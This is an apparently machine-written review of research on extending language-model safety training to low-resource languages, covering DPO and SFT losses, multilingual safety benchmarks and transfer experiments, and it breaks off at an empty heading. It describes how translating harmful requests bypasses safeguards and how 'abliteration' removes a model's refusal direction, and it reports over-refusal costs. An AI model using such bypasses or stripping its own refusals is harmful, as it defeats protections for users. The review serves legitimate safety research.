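# Extending the safety training of language models to low-resource languages: target-language data, pairwise alignment and consistency objectives

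## Background: safety training, low-resource languages and how safety is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build one in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the network to make these predictions on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. It learns grammar and facts, and gains some ability in every language that appears often enough. A pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime, so developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further, on far fewer examples, to behave like an assistant. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely.

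*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, calls a model safe if it avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased output and remains useful. Usefulness matters because a model that refused everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests.

### Why both kinds of data are mostly English

Developers seldom publish the language mix of their pretraining text. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens from only a start marker and running a language identifier over the output. For Llama 2, one of the few models with a published breakdown, the estimated and published rankings of languages correlated at 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes. So the figures below are rough, but probably not far off. They include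 Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for comparison.

| Text | English | Chinese | All other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample) | 43.0% | 4.1% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7% | 16.2% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 22.0% |

A language can make up a small share of a model's pretraining data and still contribute a lot of text. Takase and Honda put Japanese at 0.8% of Qwen 2.5's pretraining data, or about 144 billion tokens. Models can therefore hold a conversation in languages with a very small share of the data, though less well. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 87.2% in English and 56.8% in Swahili.

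Safety training has no such surplus. People have to write, translate or at least check its examples, and they have mostly done so in English. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes fine-tuning data for German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) lists these seven languages and English as the ones for which Meta safety-tuned Llama 3, which leaves out Swahili and Bengali. Even where a company invests in other languages, according to the position paper *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, the safeguards often come later and are less extensive, with translated datasets, fewer human raters and less red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

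Safety research also concentrates on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap between English and other languages, with even Chinese receiving about a tenth as much attention as English. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute the safety problem to models gaining multilingual ability in pretraining that safety training then fails to cover. In their tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4, unsafe answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

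### Two training losses: SFT and DPO

Fine-tuning lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's behaviour is from what its trainers want. Two losses recur in work on multilingual safety.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is imitation. The trainer supplies a prompt x and a good response y, and the loss is

L_SFT = −log P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response, built up token by token. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. Lowering the loss makes the written response more likely. For safety, y is typically a refusal or a harmless answer to a harmful prompt. SFT never shows the model a bad response as something to avoid.

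Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model on human judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO skips the reward model. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻, and the loss is

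L_DPO = −log σ( β log [P(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [P(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Here P_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the model after SFT, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Each fraction compares a response's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one. A larger value of the constant β keeps the model closer to the reference, because a smaller shift is then enough to lower the loss.

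At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training then raises the log-probability of the safe response by 2 and lowers that of the unsafe one by 3. With β at 0.1, the bracket becomes 0.5 and the loss drops to 0.47. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so a fall of 1 for the safe response and 6 for the unsafe one would give the same result. DPO also weights its examples so that a pair the model still ranks incorrectly produces a larger update than one it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

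Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, print a shorter version of the DPO loss:

−log σ( log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x) )

This still pushes the model towards the better response but omits β and the reference model, which would keep it close to the original model.

Neither the SFT nor the DPO loss has a term for languages other than that of the training example. Training on an English pair directly changes the probabilities of English responses, and any change in Swahili responses is a side effect.

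### Resource levels and layers

"Low-resource" describes how little text is available in a language, and such a language can still have many speakers. Deng and colleagues sort languages by their share of Common Crawl: high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. By that rule Bengali is low-resource, although they report that it has 285 million native speakers. Deng and colleagues class Arabic as medium-resource, while Bu and colleagues class it as high-resource, so averages over "low-resource languages" in different studies may not cover comparable languages. A language's resource level also depends on the model's training data. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, point out that Chinese is plentiful on the web but made up only 0.13% of Llama 2's pretraining data.

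A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, several dozen in the models that researchers usually study. Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token and passes it to the next layer. A prompt's representation at a given layer is the vector that stands for the whole prompt. Bu and colleagues, for example, use the vector at the last token. Researchers usually compare the directions of two representations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

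How similarly a model represents a prompt and its translations varies by layer. In the first layers, representations group mainly by language, so a Swahili question about cooking is closer to a Swahili question about tax than to its own English translation. In the middle layers, translations group together. Towards the end, representations separate by language again as the model prepares to produce text in a particular language. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern across several models and located a layer in each where meaning most outweighs language in how representations group. Bu and colleagues cite earlier studies that also describe shared representations in the middle layers. The pattern gives some reason to hope that safety training in English could carry over to other languages, since the middle layers represent translations similarly. It also suggests an obstacle,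 because the model produces its refusal in the final layers, where representations are again separated by language.

### Three routes, and three meanings of "pairwise"

Researchers call the high-resource language whose safe behaviour they want to spread, nearly always English, the anchor language, and the languages meant to receive that behaviour the target languages. They have tried three routes from one to the other:

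- Target-language supervision trains the model on prompts with good responses, or with good and bad ones, written in each target language.
- Pairwise alignment trains each target language separately to match the anchor.
- A consistency objective adds a term to the loss that rewards the model for treating all translations of a prompt alike.

Lemofouet and colleagues also describe methods that edit or transplant parts of a trained model's weights with little or no further training. These methods fall outside the three routes.

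The word "pairwise" causes confusion in this literature, because it has at least three uses. In pairwise alignment the pair consists of two languages, one of them always the anchor, so ten languages make nine pairs. In DPO the pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, a better and a worse one, and all of it can be in English. People call such data preference pairs, and a method can use them without aligning any languages at all. Elsewhere "pairwise" refers to every possible pairing of languages with no anchor, which for ten languages makes 45 pairs. Bu and colleagues tested a loss of this last kind as an alternative to their own. For m languages with representations z₁ to z_m, it is

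L_cos = [2 / (m(m − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(z_i, z_j)), summed over all pairs i < j

It reaches zero when all translations of a prompt point in the same direction. Despite its name, it is a consistency objective, not pairwise alignment in the sense used in the list above.

### The test sets

MultiJail is the most common test of multilingual safety. Deng and colleagues built it from 315 harmful English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from an Anthropic red-teaming collection. Native speakers translated the prompts into three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Other native speakers checked a random sample of the translations, with a target pass rate above 97%. Deng and colleagues tested the prompts both alone and with an English "jailbreak"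 text meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Scores from the two set-ups differ enormously, so a MultiJail score is hard to interpret without knowing which set-up was used.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) serves mainly as training data. It contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs labelled for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and 166,800 preference comparisons. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so later users can select pairs by safety alone. Bu and colleagues did this, keeping only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe dispreferred one, and used GPT-4o to translate the prompts. That left 2,835 training examples and 180 test prompts. With 180 prompts, one changed verdict moves a language's score by more than half a percentage point, so gaps of one or two points between methods deserve little weight.

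XSafety, from Wang and colleagues, is larger and covers more widely spoken languages. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, with 200 for each of 14 safety issues, ranging from insults and privacy to instructions meant to hijack the model. Most of the prompts come from a Chinese test set. Wang and colleagues removed those tied to Chinese culture, ran the rest through Google Translate and paid professional translators to proofread the results twice. The translators changed 15.5% of the translations in the first round, which shows that unchecked machine translation can leave errors in a test. XSafety includes Bengali but neither Swahili nor Javanese.

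All three benchmarks start with prompts in one language and translate them into others. Lemofouet and colleagues object that translated benchmarks miss harms rooted in a particular culture, such as a dangerous local product or an ethnic slur with no English equivalent. A good score on MultiJail in Swahili shows that a model handles Swahili translations of prompts about harms that concern English-speaking testers.

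Safety training can also damage a model's other abilities, and researchers check for this with MMLU, a set of 14,079 multiple-choice questions in English on 57 subjects from law to nutrition. Professional translators have translated it into 14 languages as MMMLU. Many studies use a "lite" version of MMMLU with 25 questions per subject in each language, 19,950 in all.

### The metrics

Another language model usually grades the answers. For MultiJail, Deng and colleagues translated each answer into English and asked GPT-4 to label it safe, unsafe or invalid. Invalid answers are incoherent or unrelated to the question, and they are common when a model is very weak in the language. In their trial, GPT-4 agreed closely with human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But different models can grade the same answer differently. Wang and colleagues had people judge 100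 answers on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed. ChatGPT was right in 76 cases, and most of GPT-4's errors were safe answers that it labelled unsafe.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts whose answers are judged unsafe, so lower is better. Despite the name, the prompt may be a plain question with no trick in it. The safety rate is the share of responses that the judge scores as safe, so higher is better. The two rates add up to 100% only if there are no invalid responses or the study counts them as either safe or unsafe, and that choice can change a result. Studies also use different scoring scales. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Bu and colleagues had GPT-4o score each response from 0 to 10, with safe answers above 5 and unsafe ones below.

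An average over languages can hide a language in which the model fails badly, so some studies also report the variance of the safety rates. Variance has a blind spot of its own. Suppose that a model answers nine of ten prompts safely in English and nine of ten in Swahili, but slips on a different prompt in each. The variance is zero, yet the model treats two of the ten prompts differently depending on the language. Pairwise agreement (PAG), which Bu and colleagues use, catches this. For one prompt in m languages,

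PAG = [2 / (m(m − 1))] × (number of language pairs with the same safety verdict)

If a model answers a prompt safely in English, Chinese and Arabic but unsafely in Swahili, three of the six language pairs agree and the three that include Swahili disagree, so PAG for that prompt is 3/6, or 0.5. The model's score is the average over all prompts. PAG measures only agreement, so a model that answered every harmful prompt unsafely in every language would score a perfect 1. The score is therefore informative only alongside a safety rate or an ASR.

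None of these numbers measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A method could cut the ASR in Swahili to almost zero by making the model refuse any Swahili request that sounds even slightly dangerous. MMLU is unlikely to detect this, because exam questions rarely trigger refusals. Detecting it requires harmless prompts that look risky, and the usual collections of these, XSTest and OR-Bench, are in English.

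In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) translated samples from both, and from a harder version of OR-Bench, into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They removed the tendency to refuse from copies of four safety-trained models, then used a judge model to decide whether the original or its copy gave the more helpful answer. Their "Safety Cost" for a language is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the copy's answer. Comparing each model with its own copy separates the effect of safety training from a general weakness in the language.

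In most cases, safety training reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. Several languages had both a greater loss of helpfulness and less protection from harmful answers. Qwen 3 lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards often failed to engage there. On the hardest prompts, most of the loss came from outright refusals. On the other two sets, the safety-trained models refused hardly more often than their copies, and the loss came from less complete and less practical answers, which a count of refusals would have missed.

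## How far English safety training carries to other languages

In 2023, English safety training seemed to carry over poorly to other languages. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) showed that translating harmful English requests with Google Translate raised their chance of getting past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Deng and colleagues published their MultiJail results the same month, and the two papers created an expectation that models are less safe in languages that make up less of their training text. Larger measurements from 2026 support this expectation for some models and contradict it for others.

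### Closed models in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on the MultiJail prompts in all ten languages. They ran most of the models at several sampling settings, which control how randomly each token is chosen, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times, for a total of 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal), with 4 and 5 counting as safe. On a sample of 300 responses, its safe-or-unsafe verdicts closely matched those of two human graders (kappas of 0.80 and 0.83).

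An ASR cannot show why a model failed. The model may be weak on safety generally, the prompt may be a hard one, or something may have gone wrong in that language. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the student is a model configuration, the question is a harmful prompt, and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability that configuration j answers prompt i safely in language L is

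P(safe) = σ( α_i [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, as in the DPO loss. Four of the terms matter most:

- θ_j is the configuration's general level of safety, whatever the language.
- β_i is how hard prompt i is to answer safely in English.
- γ_L is how much harder language L makes every prompt.
- τ_iL is how much harder prompt i is in language L than β_i and γ_L would predict.

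Of the other two parameters, δ_jL is how much better or worse a configuration does in a given language than it does overall, and α_i is how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

Suppose α is 1, a model's θ is 2 and a prompt's β is 0. The probability of a safe answer in English is then σ(2), or 0.88. In Swahili, the language might add 0.5 to the difficulty and the particular prompt another 1, while the model falls 0.3 below its usual level. The probability then drops to σ(0.2), or 0.55. An ASR would measure only the total drop, whereas the item response model divides it among the three causes.

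Separating γ from τ requires an extra assumption, because if every prompt is harder in Swahili, either a large γ or large τ values for all prompts could explain it. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts whose difficulty varied least between languages and held their τ values close to zero. In simulations, this selection worked well when some prompts became harder and others easier. It did worse than random selection when half the prompts deviated and all of those became harder. The split between γ and τ is therefore the least secure part of the analysis, but the study's most surprising result does not depend on that split because it also appears in the raw rates.

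Of the 61 configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in any other language. OpenAI's models mostly followed the older pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. xAI's Grok models showed the reverse, with 22.0% of answers unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the eight Grok configurations without step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%.

The count of 22 reversed configurations out of 61 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because 16 of them are four Grok models at four settings each, four are a single DeepSeek model, and two are Claude configurations. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, the figure was six of 16. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was only about 3%, so it matters little which language came last. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a sample of XSafety and again found 22 reversed configurations, out of 53, but these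 included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. XSafety lacks Swahili and Javanese, so the second test provides little evidence about low-resource languages.

A model can seem safe in Bengali because it does not understand Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok for this and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its responses. After they corrected for incomprehension, Grok was still six to nine percentage points less safe in English than in each low-resource language. In the pairs they read by hand, the English answer complied in detail while the low-resource one was a short refusal. They offer no mechanism, but the Grok configurations without reasoning also had the lowest general safety in the study, with an average θ of −0.36 against 0.92 across the study. The results for these configurations look more like a sign of weak safety in English than of English safety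 training that transferred well.

Models' answers also varied more from one attempt to the next in low-resource languages, so testing each question only once will give noisier results in Swahili than in English. Even after allowing for the language-wide effect, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were mostly in prompts about physical harms such as theft and weapons, while safety behavior carried over better for prompts about discrimination.

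Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though a few bad translations had large effects. One MultiJail translation changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car", and another changed drugging a drink to stealing one. Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts and found noticeable problems in 11%. Refusals also count as safe when the prompt is harmless. GPT-5.2 judged 45 of the 315 English prompts harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

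Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could predict safety in a language left out when fitting the model. They measured this with AUC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen safe case above a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The item response model scored 0.875 on the omitted language, although it had no estimate of that language's difficulty. Much of what determines whether an answer is safe therefore comes from the model and the prompt, and is the same across languages.

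The 16 models are mostly the small or fast members of their families, and newer ones have replaced many of them.

### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) covered far more languages, testing ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The data company Welo Data described what appears to be the same study a year earlier, in *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025). According to that report, the prompts came from five existing collections, including MultiJail. Commercial machine translation put them into the 78 languages, and people checked a sample. An automated grader scored more than 210,000 answers, which works out to about 270 prompts per model in each language.

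Migone wanted to separate what translation does from what was unsafe already, and so counted only prompts that the model had answered safely in English:

bypass rate = (prompts safe in English but unsafe in translation) / (prompts safe in English)

Averaged over the languages, the rate ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst. On these figures, English safety training leaves a large safety gap in all ten models.

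Some language families were much riskier than others, in roughly the same order for most models, but Migone warns that this order is confounded with garbled translation. All ten models received the same translated text, so if the translator garbled sentences in one language family, all ten would do worse on that family and show a similar order. Differences between models are more reliable because they arise on identical text, and they remained under every control that Migone applied.

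Model rankings also depend on how the bypass rate is calculated. Migone calculated it under three schemes for conditioning on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes, even though the responses were the same. So while the rates are evidence of a general problem, they are poor evidence of which model has it worst.

### Why the two pictures differ

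The two studies could both be right about the same model, because they measure different things. A bypass rate is the share of prompts answered safely in English that are answered unsafely in translation, so it leaves out prompts that go from unsafe to safe. Suppose a model answers 35 of 100 prompts unsafely in English and 19 in Bengali, which are about the rates of the Grok models without reasoning. If it had answered ten of those 19 safely in English, its bypass rate is 10/65, or 15%, even though it is much safer in Bengali. Some prompts would switch only because models do not answer the same way every time.

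Only three of MultiJail's ten languages are low-resource. Migone's 78 include languages with far fewer resources than those three, so few that machine translation into them is itself unreliable.

A model can seem safe in a language because it understands that language poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. GPT-4o mini's attack success rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B was 12 points less safe in Pidgin than in English but 23 points "safer" in Yoruba, which the paper attributes to poor comprehension. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model with no Hausa safety training refused all 500 harmful Hausa prompts, but a judge model rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and many did not engage with the prompt.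 The tested model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. Bad translation can have a similar effect. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) attributes low rates of harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor machine translation, because the rates rose with human translation.

Risk probably does not rise steadily as training data in a language gets scarcer, because a model that knows almost no Yoruba cannot give much help with a crime in Yoruba. It can give that help once it has learned good Yoruba, if it has learned to refuse only in English. If that is right, some languages that look safe today will become less safe as models improve in them, unless the safety training keeps up.

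The effect of translation also depends on the model. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tested several open models, the attack success rate against Olmo on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation, while Llama was most vulnerable in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found the opposite for Llama 3.1 8B in a small test that also used HarmBench requests. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 to the 375 translations into five other languages, with five to eight per language. With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

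Human graders found less severe problems than Migone did. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on a joint exercise by national AI safety bodies, in which human verdicts overrode the judge model's. Safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, with protection weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for intellectual property. The gravest kinds of misuse are less well studied. According to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, more work remains on how models' cultural blind spots affect the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

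### A controlled test: RefusEU

Outsiders rarely know which languages a developer's safety training covered, so when a finished model scores well in Thai, it may be because English training transferred or because the developer used Thai data. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by starting with models whose safety had been removed and adding it back in languages they chose.

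The starting models were 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that other people had "abliterated", which means removing a direction in the model's internal space associated with refusing. This direction is the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. A model seldom refuses once it is removed. On the test prompts, the two abliterated models had average ASRs of 59% and 68%.

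For the retraining, Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a set of preference pairs in twelve European languages. Language models wrote the harmful prompts directly in each language, covering 14 categories of harm in styles such as slang or role play. An ordinary Llama wrote the preferred response, always a refusal, and an abliterated one wrote the dispreferred response. Classifiers then filtered the results. Each language had 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test prompts. The trainers used DPO with β at 0.1 and varied only the languages:

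| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (abliterated model) | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only (2,889 pairs) | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages (17,334) | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English (31,779) | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All twelve (34,668) | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |
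| Meta's original Instruct model | 2.02% | 18.49% | 1.61% | 4.42% |

The figures are average attack success rates (ASRs). The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the low-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

English-only training eliminated most unsafe answers in every language, but the 70B model still answered 19.80% of Slovenian prompts and 13.54% of Slovak prompts unsafely. Training on all six high-resource languages lowered the Slovenian rate to 11.14%, and adding the low-resource languages themselves lowered it to 1.47%.

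The 8B model does not fit this account. In the low-resource languages, English-only training gave it a lower attack success rate than training on all twelve languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training on all twelve gave the lowest rate for both model sizes, but their table shows this only for the 70B model.

The table's comparison of the twelve-language run with the English run mixes the effect of more languages with that of more data, because the twelve-language run had twelve times as many examples. Some results are also odd, such as the ASR of 8.25% on Polish for the 70B model that had Polish data but no English, and there are no repeat runs to show how much of this is chance. The comparison with Meta's models favours the retrained ones, which learned from prompts made in the same way as the test prompts. An abliterated model could refuse before its refusals were removed,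 so retraining may partly restore an old behaviour, which is easier than teaching it from nothing. The 2,889 English pairs might therefore have less effect in a model with no earlier safety training.

The twelve languages in RefusEU are all European and use the Latin alphabet, and even the low-resource ones, such as Latvian and Slovenian, have far more text than Pashto or Javanese. If English-only training leaves a fifth of Slovenian answers unsafe in a 70B model, there is little reason to expect safer answers in Pashto, but RefusEU does not test this.

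### Refusing in the wrong language

The 8B model probably scored well after English-only training because it often stopped replying in the language of the prompt. It answered in the right language 47.3% of the time in the low-resource group, down from 84.4% before the training, and 23.4% of the time in Slovak. The 70B model almost always kept to the prompt's language. Given a harmful Slovak prompt, the 8B model could apparently fall back on an English refusal, which its training had made more likely, while the 70B model replied in Slovak, where the training had changed its behavior less.

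A further set of 8B runs, each trained on one language, supports this reading. These are the results on Slovak prompts for six of them:

| Training language | Replies in Slovak | ASR on Slovak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| French | 7.6% | 1.87% |
| Latvian | 16.0% | 18.39% |
| English | 23.4% | 3.63% |
| Slovak | 48.1% | 5.00% |
| Portuguese | 70.7% | 23.71% |
| Italian | 78.6% | 25.32% |

The models trained on Italian and Portuguese mostly answered in Slovak and were often unsafe. Those trained on French and English mostly answered in another language, presumably English, and were nearly always safe. Switching to English helps only if a model refuses harmful requests in English, so the model trained on Latvian, which was unsafe on 35% of English prompts, is only an apparent exception.

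Krasnodębska and colleagues report, without giving figures, that requiring a model to reply in the user's language can make small models, such as the 8B one, less safe. A developer might therefore accept refusals in English to keep the model safe. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b nearly always answers harmful prompts with one stock English sentence, and its attack success rate stayed below 2% in all twelve languages. But an English sentence is not much help to a Latvian speaker who asks about suicide.

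The switching may also come with a general loss of quality. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models 50 harmless writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text, and had a judge model score the results from 1 to 5. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model scored 2.05 for doing the task correctly before retraining, 1.14 after English-only training and 1.71 after training on all twelve languages. Scores on a multilingual version of MMLU hardly changed. Every pair in the training data trained the model to refuse, and none of the tests measured over-refusal.

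### Do related languages help each other?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, and give Polish with Czech and Portuguese with Spanish as examples. Training on Portuguese left an ASR of only 2.07% in Spanish, and training on Spanish left 1.93% in Portuguese. Transfer was weaker for other pairs, including Lithuanian and Latvian, which are each other's closest living relatives. Training on Lithuanian left an ASR of 13.79% in Latvian, and training on Latvian left 18.04% in Lithuanian.

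Training on English worked better than training on a language related to the target. The model trained only on English had a lower ASR in Czech (2.41%) than the one trained on Polish (5.60%), and a lower one in Spanish than the one trained on Portuguese. In seven of eleven languages, it also had a lower ASR than the model trained on the target language itself. In Latvian, for example, 6.16% of answers were unsafe after English training and 8.07% after Latvian training. The average ASR over all twelve test languages was 2.5% for the English-trained model, 3.5% for the French-trained one and 20.8% for the Latvian-trained one. All of these runs used the same number of examples, so the amount of data cannot explain the order. How well the model already knows the training language seems to matter more than how closely that language is related to the target. However, the switch to English replies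 complicates this comparison too, and the 70B model cannot settle the question because its only single-language runs used English.

### Where English-only training did transfer

Some earlier results were more favorable to English-only preference training. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that DPO on English data alone made models' text less toxic in 17 languages. Dang and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, also found that preference training in one language improved answers in others, though their aim was general quality rather than safety.

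The toxicity result is more compatible with RefusEU than it first appears. Krasnodębska and colleagues also ran their 8B models on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic language, where English-only training did best. It cut the average ASR from 18.12% to 0.99%, compared with 2.23% after training on all twelve languages. On a second toxicity test, both kinds of training gave an ASR of about 3%. Avoiding abusive language may transfer more easily than recognising and refusing a request for help with a crime, because only the latter requires the model to understand what the user wants. The 70B model's failures in Slovenian and Slovak were failures to recognise and refuse such requests, although it had no trouble writing in either language.

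## Supplying safety data in every target language

Target-language supervision teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in a language such as Swahili by training it on refusals in that language, as is already done in English. Lemofouet and colleagues call better multilingual training data the most direct response to safety failures in low-resource languages. The quickest way to get such data is to translate an English dataset, which researchers tried within months of the first reports that translated prompts could defeat GPT-4's safeguards.

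### Translating an existing dataset

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) used the machine translation model NLLB to translate the safety examples in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. They translated the examples from English into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu).

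They then trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with SFT on the good responses in all ten languages together. Next, they trained a reward model on the translated comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

For the test, they translated a published set of harmful English prompts, translated the model's answers back into English and had GPT-4 sort them into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. Their harmful rate leaves out the irrelevant answers:

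harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Irrelevant, high-resource | Irrelevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 67.0% | 75.2% |
| After SFT in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 62.2% | 71.8% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0% | 78.0% | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| Meta's own Llama 2 Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% |

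SFT lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones. (The paper reports 23 points for the high-resource languages, which does not match its own rates.) Reinforcement learning then undid much of the gain because the reward model was unreliable. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. In languages such as Hausa and Kamba, the language model was therefore trained to maximize a score that had almost nothing to do with safety.

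Even the 10-point gain in low-resource languages is doubtful. Nearly three-quarters of the answers there were irrelevant, and the harmful rate covers only the rest. Multiplying each language's harmful rate by its share of relevant answers gives the share of all prompts that got a harmful answer. That share was 20% in low-resource languages both before and after SFT, and it fell from 25% to 22% in high-resource languages. By the same measure, Llama 2 Chat was less safe in high-resource languages (32%) than in low-resource ones (21%), because it gave far more relevant answers in languages it knew well.

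Shen and colleagues also trained on one language at a time. SFT on English cut the harmful rate in English from 86% to 43% but had no effect in the low-resource languages. SFT on Kamba, a Kenyan language, didn't help even in Kamba, where the rate went from 74% to 75%.

From these results they argue that the obstacle lies in pretraining. The base model was about equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages, and the gap appeared only during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data was balanced across languages, so a shortage of Kamba examples at that stage cannot be the cause. The remaining explanation is that pretraining included too little Kamba for the model to learn much from the Kamba examples in fine-tuning.

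The argument is plausible, but little evidence supports it. The paper's one direct test used ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining. After the same SFT, ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both the low-resource and high-resource languages. If missing pretraining text were the main problem, the difference should have been larger in the low-resource languages.

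The training was also weak in every language, since the harmful rate in English was still 52% after the ten-language SFT. The Kamba examples came straight from a translation model, so the Kamba run may have failed because the translations were poor.

### Why good data is hard to get

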